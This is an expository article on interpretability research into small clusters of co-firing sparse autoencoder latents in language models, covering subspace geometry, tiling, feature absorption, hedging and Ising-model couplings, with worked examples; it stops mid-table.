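# Small clusters of co-firing sparse autoencoder latents and the subspaces they span

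## Latents, clusters and the subspace they span

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a short weighted sum of learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute, use SAEs mostly on language models. Each learned unit of an SAE is called a latent, and researchers usually study latents one at a time and give each a label, such as "legal terms" or "words beginning with W". But some latents fire together in small groups, and in some of these groups, how strongly the latents fire relative to each other seems to carry information that no single latent carries. The directions of the latents in such a group span a small subspace of the network's internal space, and researchers disagree about whether that subspace or the single latent is the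 better unit of analysis.

### From activations to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. Much of the work concerns the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, this vector has 512 numbers, so each token is represented by a point in a 512-dimensional space. Individual coordinates are often poor units of analysis. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue.

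An SAE replaces the coordinates with a dictionary of directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of latent activations f, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The matrix W has one row per latent, and b and c are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent's activation is never negative. A latent fires, or is active, when its activation is above zero. The vector dᵢ is latent i's decoder direction. It has length one and is the same on every token, while the activation fᵢ varies. There are usually far more latents than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations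 from GPT-4.

With so many directions available, there are endless ways to write the same vector as a weighted sum. Sparsity narrows the choice. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained their SAEs to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation. The researcher chooses λ. Fixing the length of the decoder directions closes a loophole, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

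The L1 penalty limits the number of active latents only indirectly, and it also shrinks their activations. If a single latent should reconstruct a vector of length a along its direction, the activation f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2, which is too small by a constant amount. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero, and is trained on reconstruction error alone. In their tests, TopK reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version at the same sparsity.

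The decoder adds a separate term for each latent, and that term does not depend on the other latents, so it is natural to label latents individually by asking what makes each one fire and how it affects later layers. Bricken and colleagues use those two questions to test whether a decomposition is useful. Cunningham and colleagues automated the labelling. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict the latent's activation on other passages, and the latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A latent for the letter W scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. The procedure does not compare how strongly different latents fire.

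Researchers still interpret latents one at a time. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe researchers finding transcripts of worrying behaviour and then picking out important active latents, such as those for distress or for the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that when several latents jointly represent one thing, inspecting them in isolation can miss the meaning or suggest a false one.

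### Features that need more than one direction

The SAE's weighted sum is modeled on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks generally represent features linearly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. A feature here is something the model represents, such as the language of the text, while a latent is a unit of the SAE that may or may not match a feature.

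A 512-dimensional space has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, features therefore have directions that are only almost perpendicular, because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many of these. The overlap causes interference, in which an active feature makes others look slightly active. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored extra features at overlapping angles. Sparsity reduces the harm from overlap, because features that interfere are seldom active together. A pair of latents that overlap and often fire together is hard to reconcile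 with this explanation.

Researchers disagree about how much the word "linear" rules out in the linear representation hypothesis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the hypothesis into two claims, that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that the model's state is a sparse sum of such representations. They reject the first claim. Chris Olah conceded in a response in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the earlier definition had conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale as vectors do. Olah thinks the second idea matters more, and it allows a feature to fill a plane. Each direction from the origin of that plane then has a fixed meaning, and distance from the origin is intensity.

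Even that reading has exceptions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports no consensus on the right formulation and points to "value-coding" features, whose position along a direction gives a quantity such as a map coordinate. Doubling a coordinate gives a different place rather than a more intense version of the same place. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the assumption that a layer stores features linearly from the assumption that the next layer can read them back linearly.

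Engels and colleagues found evidence for features of two or more dimensions in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, which represent the days of the week in order around a circle. A single direction can't represent the circle, because projecting it onto a line puts points from opposite arcs on top of each other. They therefore keep superposition but describe the activation vector as a sum of sparse, low-dimensional features, each in its own small subspace and almost perpendicular to the rest. They also require each feature to be irreducible, which roughly means that no change of axes breaks it into simpler ones.

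*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) shows how easily such a feature can be mistaken for a single direction. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of the number of characters in the current line of fixed-width text. The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions are needed to capture 95% of their variance. Even so, a linear regression on the activation vector predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which by itself would look like strong evidence for one direction.

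A plane could also hold two one-dimensional features that happen to occur together. Olah suggests testing for continuity. If a model's representation of "midnight on Tuesday" lies between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours one continuous feature over a set of separate ones.

### Cluster, span and cone

A cluster is a group of latents that a researcher treats together, either because they co-fire (are active on the same token) or because their decoder directions lie in a shared subspace. These criteria can give different groups, since latents with perpendicular decoder directions may always fire together, and latents with similar directions may fire on different tokens.

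The span of a cluster is the set of all weighted sums of its decoder directions, with positive or negative weights. Two directions that are not parallel span a plane. The cone is the part of the span made up of sums with no negative weights. An SAE's activations are never negative, so the cluster's contribution to a reconstruction always lies in the cone.

Take two latents with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and ignore the offset b. If their activations are 3 and 1, their joint contribution is

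3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 0.8)

Swapping the activations gives (2.8, 2.4). The same two latents are active in both cases, and the two vectors, both about 3.69 long, differ only in angle.

| Activations | Contribution | Length | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0° |
| 3 and 1 | (3.6, 0.8) | 3.69 | 13° |
| 6 and 2 | (7.2, 1.6) | 7.38 | 13° |
| 1 and 3 | (2.8, 2.4) | 3.69 | 41° |
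| 0 and 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 53° |

The ratio of the two activations sets the angle. Doubling both doubles the length without changing the angle, which Olah interprets as the same content at greater intensity. If the feature is value-coding, the length may also encode content.

The cone covers only the angles from 0 to about 53 degrees. Producing (0, 1), for example, would require weights of −0.75 and 1.25, but an SAE cannot use negative weights. Covering every angle in a plane with non-negative weights takes at least three directions, so two latents can span the plane of a circle but fail to reconstruct most of the circle.

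The accuracy of the ratio that a researcher reads from an SAE also depends on the encoder. Cunningham and colleagues used the decoder directions as the rows of W. In the example, with the offsets at zero, that encoder would take the dot product of (3.6, 0.8) with each direction and return 3.6 and 2.8, because the directions overlap. The true ratio of 3 to 1 would then appear as about 1.3 to 1. An encoder with separate rows, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), recovers 3 and 1 exactly. The L1 penalty instead makes the ratio more uneven. With λ = 1, the activations that minimise the loss for this vector are about 2.69 and 0.69, so the ratio rises to nearly 4 to 1 and the angle falls from 13 degrees to 10.

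### Co-firing, meaning and use

Three claims about a cluster are easy to confuse: that its latents co-fire, that their relative strengths mean something, and that the model uses their span as a unit. Suppose one latent fires on French and another on contracts. They will co-fire on French contracts, but their ratio may reflect only how French and how contractual the passage is. Even if the ratio does track some further quantity, later layers might read each direction separately, so that the ratio is useful to the researcher but not used by the model. Counting is enough to establish co-firing, but the other two claims need experiments, and the following sections test them.

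Co-firing counts should be compared with the rate expected by chance. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 1% of tokens will co-fire on about one token in 10,000, and a latent that fires on nearly every token will co-fire with nearly every other latent. Bhalla and colleagues add that latents may co-fire more often than chance either because they represent parts of one structure or because they represent separate concepts that tend to appear in the same texts.

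Which latents co-fire also shifts with context. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) recorded the latents active on a noun, then put up to five adjectives in front of it. Typically between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents switched off, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. The losses grew as adjectives were added. Some loss is unavoidable in a TopK SAE, because a new latent can become active only if another switches off. The comparison records only whether each latent is active, not how strongly it fires.

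Gurnee and colleagues do look at activation strengths. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works across several layers, and found ten latents that respond to the character count. Each covers a range of counts, which is called tiling, and two are active for most counts. On one word, for instance, the active latents were one for roughly 35 to 55 characters and one for roughly 45 to 65. As the count rises, one activation falls while the next one grows. Combining the ten latents' directions two or three at a time closely reproduces the average vectors for all 150 counts, which would be impossible if only the identity of the active latents mattered.

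To test whether the model uses the subspace, Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt with a character count of 42 and replaced only the six-dimensional part of the activation vector with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line. Deleting the subspace did serious damage only where the next token was a line break. These results are good evidence that the model uses the subspace, although the six dimensions came from the averaged activations and not from the latents' own span. Gurnee and colleagues also warn against assuming that a span belongs to its latents alone. Under superposition, other features may have components inside it, and deleting it would harm those features too. They consider the deletion better justified here because the character-count subspace is densely active, which makes it poorly suited to sharing with other features.

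## Why training spreads one feature over several latents

The SAE training objective has no term for groups of latents, so groups such as the ten character-count latents are a side effect of training. Some groups come from a shortage of active latents, some from the L1 penalty, and some from correlations between features in the data.

### Covering a plane one latent at a time

Suppose a feature can take any value on a circle in some plane. Two perpendicular directions span the plane, so if both can be active at once, with positive or negative weights, they reconstruct every point exactly. If only one can be active on each input, each direction accurately reconstructs only the points near its line, so covering the circle takes many directions.

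Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. Let d be the number of dimensions of the feature's subspace, t the length of the feature's vectors, k the number of latents that may be active at once, and ε the largest acceptable reconstruction error on any input. If k is smaller than d, the number of directions N that the dictionary needs satisfies

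N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

The constant C depends on d, on k and on how much of the subspace the feature fills, but not on ε.

For the circle, d = 2 and k = 1, so the exponent is 1 and halving the error at least doubles the bound. The exact number of lines needed is also easy to calculate. A line through the origin passes within ε of a point on the circle if the angle between them is at most β = arcsin(ε/t). Each line therefore covers two arcs of width 2β, one at each end, and covering the whole circle takes π/(2β) lines, rounded up. The theorem allows negative weights, but an SAE latent can only fire positively, so it covers only one of the two arcs and the number needed roughly doubles.

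| Error allowed (ε/t) | Lines needed | SAE latents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 6 |
| 10% | 16 | 32 |
| 1% | 158 | 315 |

The exponent comes from a counting argument. Any k directions span a subspace of at most k dimensions, and the points within ε of that subspace cover at most about (ε/t)^(d−k) of the sphere. A dictionary of N directions has at most about N^k such subspaces. The regions within ε of them must together cover the feature, so N^k must be at least (t/ε)^(d−k), up to constant factors. Taking the k-th root gives the bound on N.

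Allowing a few more latents to fire therefore makes the bound grow much more slowly as the error shrinks. For a 16-dimensional feature, cutting the error by a factor of ten multiplies the bound by 10^15 if one latent may fire, by 1,000 if four may, and by 10 if eight may. If 16 may fire, 16 directions are enough for any error.

Two conditions limit where the theorem applies. First, the feature must fill a patch of the sphere of radius t in its subspace, which a curve does not do in more than two dimensions. The character-count curve winds through six dimensions, but a curve of fixed length needs a number of directions that grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of dimensions. Second, fewer than d latents must be available for the feature. The SAEs in Dalili and Mahdavi's own GPT-2 experiments use between 30 and 240 active latents per token, so a two-dimensional feature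 such as the circle of weekdays should rarely lack a second latent unless many other features compete for the same slots.

Dalili and Mahdavi compared the k = 1 case with real activations. They took the part of GPT-2's activation vectors that an SAE's time-related latents reconstruct, which has about ten main dimensions, and approximated each vector with the single best of N decoder directions. The largest error fell slowly as N grew, as the theorem predicts, since in ten dimensions doubling N lowers the minimum error by only about 7%. The agreement is only weak evidence because they fitted the height of the theoretical curve to the data and chose to limit each approximation to one latent.

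### Why the L1 penalty favours extra directions

The L1 penalty can make a third latent in a plane worthwhile even when an SAE needs only two. Dalili and Mahdavi use the same L1-penalised loss as Cunningham and colleagues, except that they halve the squared error, which changes only the scale of λ. For example, if λ = 1 and the activation vector is (3, 3), the SAE can use either two latents along the axes or one along the diagonal, whose direction is (0.71, 0.71).

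| Active latents | Best activations | Error term | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 3.24 | 0.5 | 3.24 | 3.74 |

Most of the saving comes from the penalty. Reaching (3, 3) exactly takes a total activation of 6 with the axis latents but only 4.24 with the diagonal latent, because the diagonal latent points directly at (3, 3).

With the axis latents at their best values of 2 and 2, the leftover error is (1, 1). Raising a new latent's activation slightly above zero reduces the error term at a rate equal to the dot product of its direction with this leftover, and increases the penalty at rate λ. For the diagonal, the dot product is √2, which is more than λ = 1, so adding the latent lowers the loss. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the same holds for every direction in the subspace except the basis directions and their negatives. The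 loss falls on inputs whose coordinates are all larger than λ in size and have the same signs as the new direction's. On other inputs the new latent can stay off and leave the loss unchanged, so the average loss falls.

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, so training also determines the directions of any that are not needed to span a feature's subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a dictionary that contains a basis for this subspace plus duplicates of the basis directions. Turning one duplicate towards the diagonal, even by an arbitrarily small angle, lowers the loss. At least under their assumptions, this dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the loss.

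Adding latents reduces the loss by less as the plane fills up. Consider a ring of evenly spaced latents in the plane and an input of the same length as (3, 3), halfway between two neighbours. With λ = 1, the loss for that input is 5 with four latents, 4.01 with eight and 3.81 with sixteen, and no number of latents can bring it below 3.74. In each ring, the best code for the input uses only the two neighbours. The penalty thus favours a family of latents in one plane that fire singly or in adjacent pairs.

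In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. SAEs with more latents tiled the circle more finely and reached a slightly lower loss. The loss levelled off only once dozens of latents tiled the circle. But when the points' distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs did not tile, and the loss levelled off with fewer latents.

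Dalili and Mahdavi's argument does not predict this second result, because it uses the best possible activations for every input. A ReLU encoder has only one dot product and one threshold per latent. Suppose a latent fires when the dot product of the input with its direction exceeds 0.92. It fires within about 23 degrees of its direction at radius 1 and within about 63 degrees at radius 2, but it never fires at radius 0.5. The width of a latent's tile therefore depends on the radius, which is a likely reason for the early plateau. If features in language models vary in intensity as well as in angle, the L1 pressure towards tiling may be weaker than the theorem implies.

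Tiling a common feature also leaves fewer latents for rarer ones. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE that allocates its latents to minimise total loss, where tiling the most common feature more finely keeps reducing the loss and every other feature needs one latent. With 100 million latents, the simulated SAE represented only 3 million features. They leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows the frequencies or the geometry of the features in a real network.

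### What happens when active latents run short

The L1 result does not cover TopK SAEs, which do not penalize the size of an activation. In a TopK SAE, the two axis latents reconstruct (3, 3) exactly, and the diagonal latent's only advantage is that it leaves one of the k slots free for another feature. That advantage should matter more when slots are scarce.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested this with synthetic data. Each activation vector was the sum of four features plus a little noise. The features came from a pool of 256, each with a known subspace of 1 to 16 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on about 12 million vectors, allowing either 64 or 32 active latents per vector. For each feature, they then counted the latents responsible for 90% of what the SAE wrote into that feature's subspace, measured by squared length.

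| Feature's dimensions | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per feature, 64 active | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| Latents per feature, 32 active | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |
| Variance explained, 64 active | 99.5% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.6% | 92.6% |
| Variance explained, 32 active | 99.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 47.1% |

When 64 latents are active per input, the autoencoder uses about two latents per dimension of a feature, presumably one for each direction along every axis, because activations cannot be negative. About half of these would fire on any one input, so a 16-dimensional feature needs around 16 active latents. When only 32 latents are active per input, that is half the total, and three other features also need some of them. The 16-dimensional feature is then split across hundreds of latents, while the four-dimensional features keep their groups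 of about eight.

The SAE also stops reconstructing the 16-dimensional features properly, so the figure of 646.8 reflects poor reconstruction as much as fine tiling. Two budgets are too few to check the exponent in the covering bound. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a TopK SAE can fragment a large feature when too few latents can be active, even without an L1 penalty.

The evidence from real models is less clear. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped similar decoder directions in published SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then divided the number of latents in each group by the number of dimensions that hold 80% of the group's variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral. But a small group of perpendicular directions, which has no redundancy, would have a ratio of roughly 1.25 to 1.5 because of the 80% cut-off, so the Mistral median is not far above that baseline. Bhalla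 and colleagues give more direct evidence of tiling, based on the ranges over which individual latents fire.

### Splitting and absorption

Clusters can also form when every feature is one-dimensional. Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting, in which a latent for a general feature in a small SAE is replaced by several more specific latents in a larger one. For example, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) formally defines feature splitting as a case where the specific latents together cover the general latent's inputs and hardly overlap. Latents that split this way may point in similar directions, but they seldom co-fire. Dalili and Mahdavi use "feature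 splitting" more broadly, for any feature that needs more directions than may be active at once.

Feature absorption is a less orderly kind of splitting that occurs when features form a hierarchy. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "short", since "short" always starts with S. The parent's latent fails to fire on some of the children, and those children's own latents supply the missing parent feature.

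Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space, each of strength 1 when present. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. Then they let one feature, the child, occur only when another, the parent, was present. The parent latent switched off whenever the child was present, and the child latent's decoder direction became a mixture of both features.

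The same diagonal shortcut applies when a child feature occurs only with its parent. If the parent feature is (1, 0) and the child feature is (0, 1), the SAE has to reconstruct only (1, 0) and (1, 1). Reconstructing (1, 1) takes a total activation of 2 with separate latents, but √2, or about 1.41, with one latent along the diagonal. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post on the same toy model, gives sample activations of 1.42 for the child latent and 0 for the parent latent.

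Chanin and colleagues also prove that reconstruction error does nothing to prevent absorption. Call the parent feature p and the child feature q, and let δ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. The parent latent has encoder row p − δq and decoder direction p. The child latent has encoder row q and decoder direction q + δp. When both features are present, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, so the reconstruction is

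(1 − δ)p + (q + δp) = p + q

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, while the total activation falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises. In the proof, the child's decoder direction can have a length greater than one, which exaggerates the drop. With the length fixed at one, the total still falls, but only to 1.41.

The same thing happens in language models. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent is about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Switching off the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After they removed the latent's "starts with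 S" component, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs.

*Tree SAE* (2026) describes a related shortcut that needs no hierarchy, in which latents represent combinations such as "red triangle". These latents reconstruct as well as separate latents for "red" and "triangle", but fewer have to be active.

### When absorption is incomplete

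With full absorption, the two features always occur together on a child input, but their latents never co-fire. With partial absorption, the latents do co-fire, and their relative strengths can be misleading. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports results for a parent whose strength varies slightly (standard deviation 0.1).

| Parent feature | Child feature | Parent latent | Child latent |
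|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.14 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.37 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.37 |

The child latent adds a fixed amount of the parent feature, roughly 0.8 judging by where the parent latent stops firing. When the input contains more of the parent feature, the parent latent adds the rest. The parent and child features are equally strong, although the ratio in the second row, taken at face value, would make the parent feature about a seventh as strong as the child feature.

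In this toy case, the span of the two latents is more reliable than their activations, which give the wrong answer when read separately. The parent latent's direction is still the parent feature, and the child latent's direction is a mixture of the two features, so together the latents span the same plane as the features. Adding the two latents' contributions gives the right answer, a point in that plane with roughly equal amounts of parent and child.

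Whether two latents co-fire can depend on the L1 penalty. In another version of the experiment, the child feature occurs with the parent feature 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both features are present and the L1 coefficient is 0.005, the parent latent fires at 0.61 and the child latent at 1.07. With a coefficient of 0.02, only the child latent fires, at 1.40. Counting co-firing would therefore show a strong link between the latents in the first SAE and none in the second, even though the features occur in the same pattern in both runs.

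### What tied weights change

Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ, because the parent latent's encoder row must contain a negative amount of the child feature, to switch the latent off when the child feature is present, while its decoder direction contains none. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* therefore tests tied weights, which force each encoder row to equal the latent's decoder direction. The tied SAE recovered the true features despite the hierarchy. It also recovered them with ten features in nine dimensions, where the features have to overlap, but it no longer reconstructed the inputs perfectly.

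With tied weights, the parent and child latents fire together on every child input. They co-fire more often than in the untied SAE, which is more accurate because the features do occur together. This benefit requires nearly perpendicular features, because a tied encoder computes the wrong activations for overlapping latents, such as neighbouring tiles on a circle.

Tied weights also fail when the SAE has too few latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) gave an SAE a single latent for a parent and a child feature. Ideally the latent would track the parent and ignore the child. But when they calculated the loss of a tied latent for different mixtures of the two features, the minimum was always at a mixture, with or without an L1 penalty. They call this hedging. Representing both features imperfectly gives a lower reconstruction error than representing one perfectly.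 Negatively correlated features also caused hedging without a hierarchy, and the latent then picked up a negative amount of the second feature.

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. They then checked how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even those with 65,536 latents had some.

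An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few of them are allowed to be active. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with five features, two of them present on average, in which one feature tended to occur with each of the other four. They trained a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents, whereas TopK fixes the number on each input. With an average of 2, the SAE learned the correct features. With an average of 1.8, it moved away from the correct features even though training started there, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the shared feature.

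In a larger toy model with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with a budget of only five active latents. Its mean squared error was 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions. They prove that when the budget is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error. The mixing makes decoder directions overlap, so a group of latents with similar directions may share a subspace only because the budget was too small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that most SAEs in common use have too small a budget.

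### Telling the causes apart

Co-firing in a single SAE can therefore reflect one multi-dimensional feature, separate features that occur together, or an artefact of training. Retraining the SAE with a different penalty, width or number of active latents helps identify artefacts. If a pair of latents co-fires at only one setting, as in the 95% example, the co-firing is weak evidence about the model's features.

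Retraining is less useful for deciding whether a cluster represents one feature or two. If the feature is circular, its plane may persist across SAEs while the tiles within it move. The plane of a parent and a child feature may also persist, because absorption can rearrange the latents without changing their span. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look at how the activations are distributed within the plane, and in particular whether some choice of axes splits them into two simpler features. The plane itself may also be wrong, because hedging can tilt a latent towards a feature outside it.

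## Capture, tiling and dilution in trained autoencoders

How much a small cluster can tell a researcher depends on how the SAE has divided the feature among its latents. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, which are easy to picture with the circle of weekdays. In capture, the same few latents fire on every day of the week and only their strengths change. In tiling, one latent fires on Monday, another on Tuesday and so on, with perhaps two firing near a border. In dilution, several partly redundant latents fire on each day, and the active set shifts gradually over the week, so that many latents take part overall. (Bhalla and colleagues use "tiling" for dilution as well, and call the one-at-a-time arrangement shattering.)

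Reconstruction error doesn't distinguish these arrangements, because reconstruction can succeed in all three (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026, *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*). To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at which latents fire where.

### When a compact group is guaranteed

Bhalla and colleagues treat an activation vector as a sum of points from a few manifolds, which are smooth curves, surfaces or higher-dimensional shapes. Each manifold lies in its own low-dimensional subspace and corresponds to one feature. An SAE captures a feature at precision ε if there is one fixed, compact group S of latents such that, for every point x of the feature,

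‖x − Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summing over the latents i in S

The group S must be the same for every point, though the activations fᵢ may vary. Latents outside S may also fire, as long as S alone approximates the point to within ε.

Their recovery theorem gives conditions under which this must happen. Suppose the feature lies in a k-dimensional subspace, once any constant offset is subtracted, and the dictionary contains k latents whose decoder directions span exactly that subspace. Let μ be the dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its decoder directions. If

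μ < 1/(2k − 1)

and the SAE reconstructs every point of the feature with an error of at most η, then it captures the feature at a precision proportional to η.

To see why overlap matters, suppose a feature fills a plane and the dictionary has latents along both axes and the diagonal, as in the L1 example. The SAE can reconstruct (3, 3) perfectly by firing only the diagonal latent. The axis latents span the plane but contribute nothing on this input, so they do not capture the feature. The condition excludes this dictionary because the diagonal has a cosine of 0.71 with each axis.

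In the proof, low coherence limits how much the SAE's activations can differ from the ideal ones. If both sets of activations reconstruct the point well and the decoder directions barely overlap, the latents outside the group can have only a small total activation, so dropping them adds little reconstruction error. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − (2k − 1)μ), so the guarantee weakens as μ nears the limit. For a three-dimensional feature, this factor is 2 when μ is 0.1 and 20 when μ is 0.19.

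| Feature's dimensions (k) | μ must be below | Every pair of directions must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 70.5° apart |
| 3 | 0.200 | 78.5° apart |
| 6 | 0.091 | 84.8° apart |

One pair of latents in the dictionary with a cosine similarity of 0.5 (60 degrees apart) is enough to break the condition for every feature of two or more dimensions, even if neither latent is related to the feature.

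Trained dictionaries contain much closer pairs. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, studied more than 600 SAEs and counted two latents as redundant when their decoder cosine exceeded 0.7. In standard ReLU SAEs, about a quarter of the top ten latents, ranked by average share of total activation, belonged to such a pair. In one pair from an SAE for Pythia-160M, with a cosine of 0.74, one latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together.

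Pairs this close would not arise by chance. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and the closest pair among 32,768 random directions in that space has a cosine of about 0.09. A random dictionary of that size would therefore meet the condition for features of up to five dimensions. Training brings some directions closer together, partly because of the L1 penalty and absorption.

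The theorem gives a sufficient condition for capture, so a dictionary that fails it may still capture a feature. For example, a close pair of latents that fires on determiners is unlikely to affect the capture of the weekday feature. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary contains k suitable latents, which training may not produce.

Bhalla and colleagues' theorem also assumes that orthogonal matching pursuit computes the activations, which doesn't match a working SAE. This procedure picks one latent at a time, always the one best aligned with what remains unexplained, and refits all the weights after each pick. Unlike an SAE's activations, these weights can be negative.

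A circle centred on the origin, for example, needs at least three latents because activations are non-negative. Any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute cosine of 0.5 or more, which breaks the condition for k = 2. Even if the three latents are well spaced, no input needs more than two of them to fire, so no fixed group fires on the whole circle. The problem is milder for a circle displaced from the origin, because the whole circle may then lie inside the cone of three latents that all fire on every point of it.

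### Couplings between latents

Finding the latents that share a feature requires a measure of how strongly each pair is linked. Comparing a pair's co-firing rate with the rate expected by chance corrects for latents that fire very often, but two latents may still co-fire only because each tends to fire with a third.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore fit an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe interacting magnetic spins. It ignores activation strengths and sets sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The probability of a whole firing pattern s is

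p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j fire together more often than their fields and their links to other latents would predict, and negative if they do so less often. If it is zero, then knowing whether one of them fires says nothing about the other once the state of all the remaining latents is known.

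With only two latents, the coupling has a simple formula:

J = ¼ ln [p(both) × p(neither) / (p(only the first) × p(only the second))]

For example, suppose that each latent fires on 1% of tokens. By chance, they would co-fire on 0.01%.

| Tokens with both active | Compared with chance | Coupling J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 times as many | 1.32 |
| 0.01% | the same | 0 |
| 0.001% | a tenth as many | −0.58 |

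Negative couplings take more data to detect. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, we would expect this pair to co-fire ten times by chance and once with a coupling of −0.58, so the evidence for the link is about nine missing co-firings.

The signs of the couplings between latents differ across capture, tiling and dilution. Couplings are positive among latents that capture a feature, because they all fire when it is present, and negative among latents that tile a feature, because they exclude each other. In a diluted feature, latents covering the same region fire together while those covering distant regions do not, so the couplings are a mix of positive and negative.

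Bhalla and colleagues summarise the signs with the signed cohesion ρ, the share of pairs with a positive coupling minus the share with a negative one. They classify a group by its size and by whether ρ is above a threshold τ, below −τ or in between. Three latents that always fire together have ρ = 1, and six that only fire one at a time have ρ = −1. If the six instead form two sets of three, and each set fires together on its own half of the feature, 6 pairs are positive and 9 are negative, so ρ = −0.2.

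| | Capture | Tiling | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
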